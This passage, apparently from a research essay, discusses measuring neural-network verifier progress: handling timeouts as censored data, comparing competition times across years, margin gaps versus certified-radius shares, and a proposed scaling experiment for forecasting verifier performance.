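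The change of design may not matter to someone who only needs a large network with a guarantee. The new design may even be more promising, because its certified accuracy grows with size instead of collapsing. However, the network with the best certificates at radius 1 misclassifies 59% of unaltered photographs.

### Other yardsticks

Counting the inputs that a verifier settles with a fixed amount of computation shows what that amount can achieve, but the limit has to stay the same from one result to the next. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) reports that the competition includes a time limit in each problem's definition. Elsewhere, researchers choose their own limits. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports trying several and settling on 900 and 1,800 seconds, which let the tools match their good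 competition scores. This is fair to the tools, but a series of such results would reflect changes in the limit as well as changes in the verifiers.

The choice between counting cases and measuring running time also matters. On a set of problems about the stability of neural controllers, clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but reduced running time by only 27%. The program verified 40 problems with or without clipping. On another benchmark, clipping halved the number of cases but made the program take 80% longer.

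Solving times contain more information than counts, provided that timeouts stay in the analysis. A timeout at 200 seconds is a censored observation, meaning the true time is unknown but exceeds 200 seconds. Leaving timeouts out makes better verifiers look slower. β-CROWN averaged 6.4 seconds on the CNN-B-Adv images it proved, and BICCOS averaged 17.8. As Zhou and colleagues point out, averages rise because the newly proved images are harder. If times are capped at 200 seconds and every unproved image counts as 200, the average over the 130 images that survived the attack falls from 58.5 seconds for β-CROWN to 47.2 for BICCOS.

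Dropping timeouts can distort accuracy too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports robustness only for the queries that its verifier settled within 45 seconds. Between 1% and 5% of the queries in its main experiments timed out, so the effect there is small. Excluding timeouts from β-CROWN's results on CNN-B-Adv would remove 35 of the 200 images and raise the share verified as robust from 47.5% to 57.6%.

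An analyst can use censored times to estimate how verification time grows with network size, as long as a fair share of problems finishes at each size. A run that exhausts memory or stops early without an answer is not an ordinary timeout. An image with an adversarial example can't be proved robust, so the analysis should measure the time to either prove robustness or find an adversarial example.

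Competition reports publish the time for each problem, but comparing these times across years can mislead. On many of the easy ACAS Xu problems in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), α,β-CROWN took less than 0.1 seconds. In Kaulen and colleagues' results for 2025, it took nearly 8 seconds on problems that look equally easy. The tool itself probably did not slow down that much. In 2021, the organisers subtracted each tool's start-up time, and a change in that practice could explain most of the difference.

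Margin gaps avoid the floor at zero, since a bound of −40 is measurably worse than a bound of −4 even though both proofs fail. Soletskyi and Dalrymple could therefore track how looseness grew across network sizes. But margin gaps also depend on the scale of a network's outputs. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every margin gap ten times larger without changing any classification, and networks of different sizes may differ in output scale. To compare them, an analyst would have to divide each gap by something with the same units, such as the network's typical margin on unaltered images.

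Certified radius as a share of attack radius needs no such correction and avoids an arbitrary choice of ε. If a verifier proves an image robust up to 0.02 and an attack first succeeds at 0.04, the share is 50%. Almost any sound verifier succeeds on a correctly classified image at a small enough radius, so the share falls towards zero without reaching it. Suppose an image on a second network has the same attack radius but a certified radius of 0.0002. Both images count as unproved at ε = 0.03, but the second has a share of only 0.5%.

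An attack that overestimates the distance by 4%, as Marro and Lombardi's pool did on small MNIST networks, lowers the share by only about 4% of its value but can change the accuracy gap by many points. This share seems the best of the four measures for forecasting across sizes. Its main drawback is that each image needs repeated verification.

### An experiment that could support an extrapolation

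Soletskyi and Dalrymple's experiment is a good model because it used one family of networks and a measure with no floor. But it increased the number of inputs and the width together. A version that separates them could use the CNN-B architecture:

1. Build six versions that differ only in the number of filters and units per layer, with about 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000, 80,000 and 160,000 hidden units. Train each five times with the same adversarial training recipe.
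2. Choose 200 new test images and use them for every network. Exclude misclassified images from the radius measurements, but report how many there are.
3. Find each image's attack radius with several different attacks. Include some much smaller networks on which a complete verifier can find the exact radius, to measure the attacks' error.
4. Take three verifiers from different years, fix their settings before training the networks, and run them on one type of machine. Test them for false proofs on networks with planted adversarial examples.
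5. Find each image's certified radius by repeated halving, and record every solving time, timeout and memory failure.
6. Fit the trend on the four smaller sizes. Publish a prediction, with its uncertainty, for the two larger ones before testing them.

With seven verifier runs per image and a limit of 200 seconds per run, this would take at most 7,000 hours on one graphics processor, or under five days on 64. Separate series could then vary depth and input size. Enlarging the same photographs would increase the input size without making their content more complex.

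Suppose a verifier certifies a median of 60% of the attack radius for networks with 5,000 units and 42% for networks with 40,000. Each doubling in size then multiplies the share by about 0.89, which predicts 33% at 160,000 units. If all three verifiers certified close to that share for the larger networks, extrapolating by another factor of about four would be reasonable for this architecture and training method. A model a thousand times larger would still be ten doublings away. If each doubling multiplied the share by 0.85 instead of 0.89, the forecast for that model would be too high by a factor of about 1.6.

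To forecast progress, researchers would also need to run each new verifier on the same networks when it is released, without tuning it for those networks. Three existing verifiers give a starting point, but researchers would need several more years of results to tell a steady rate from a few sudden gains.
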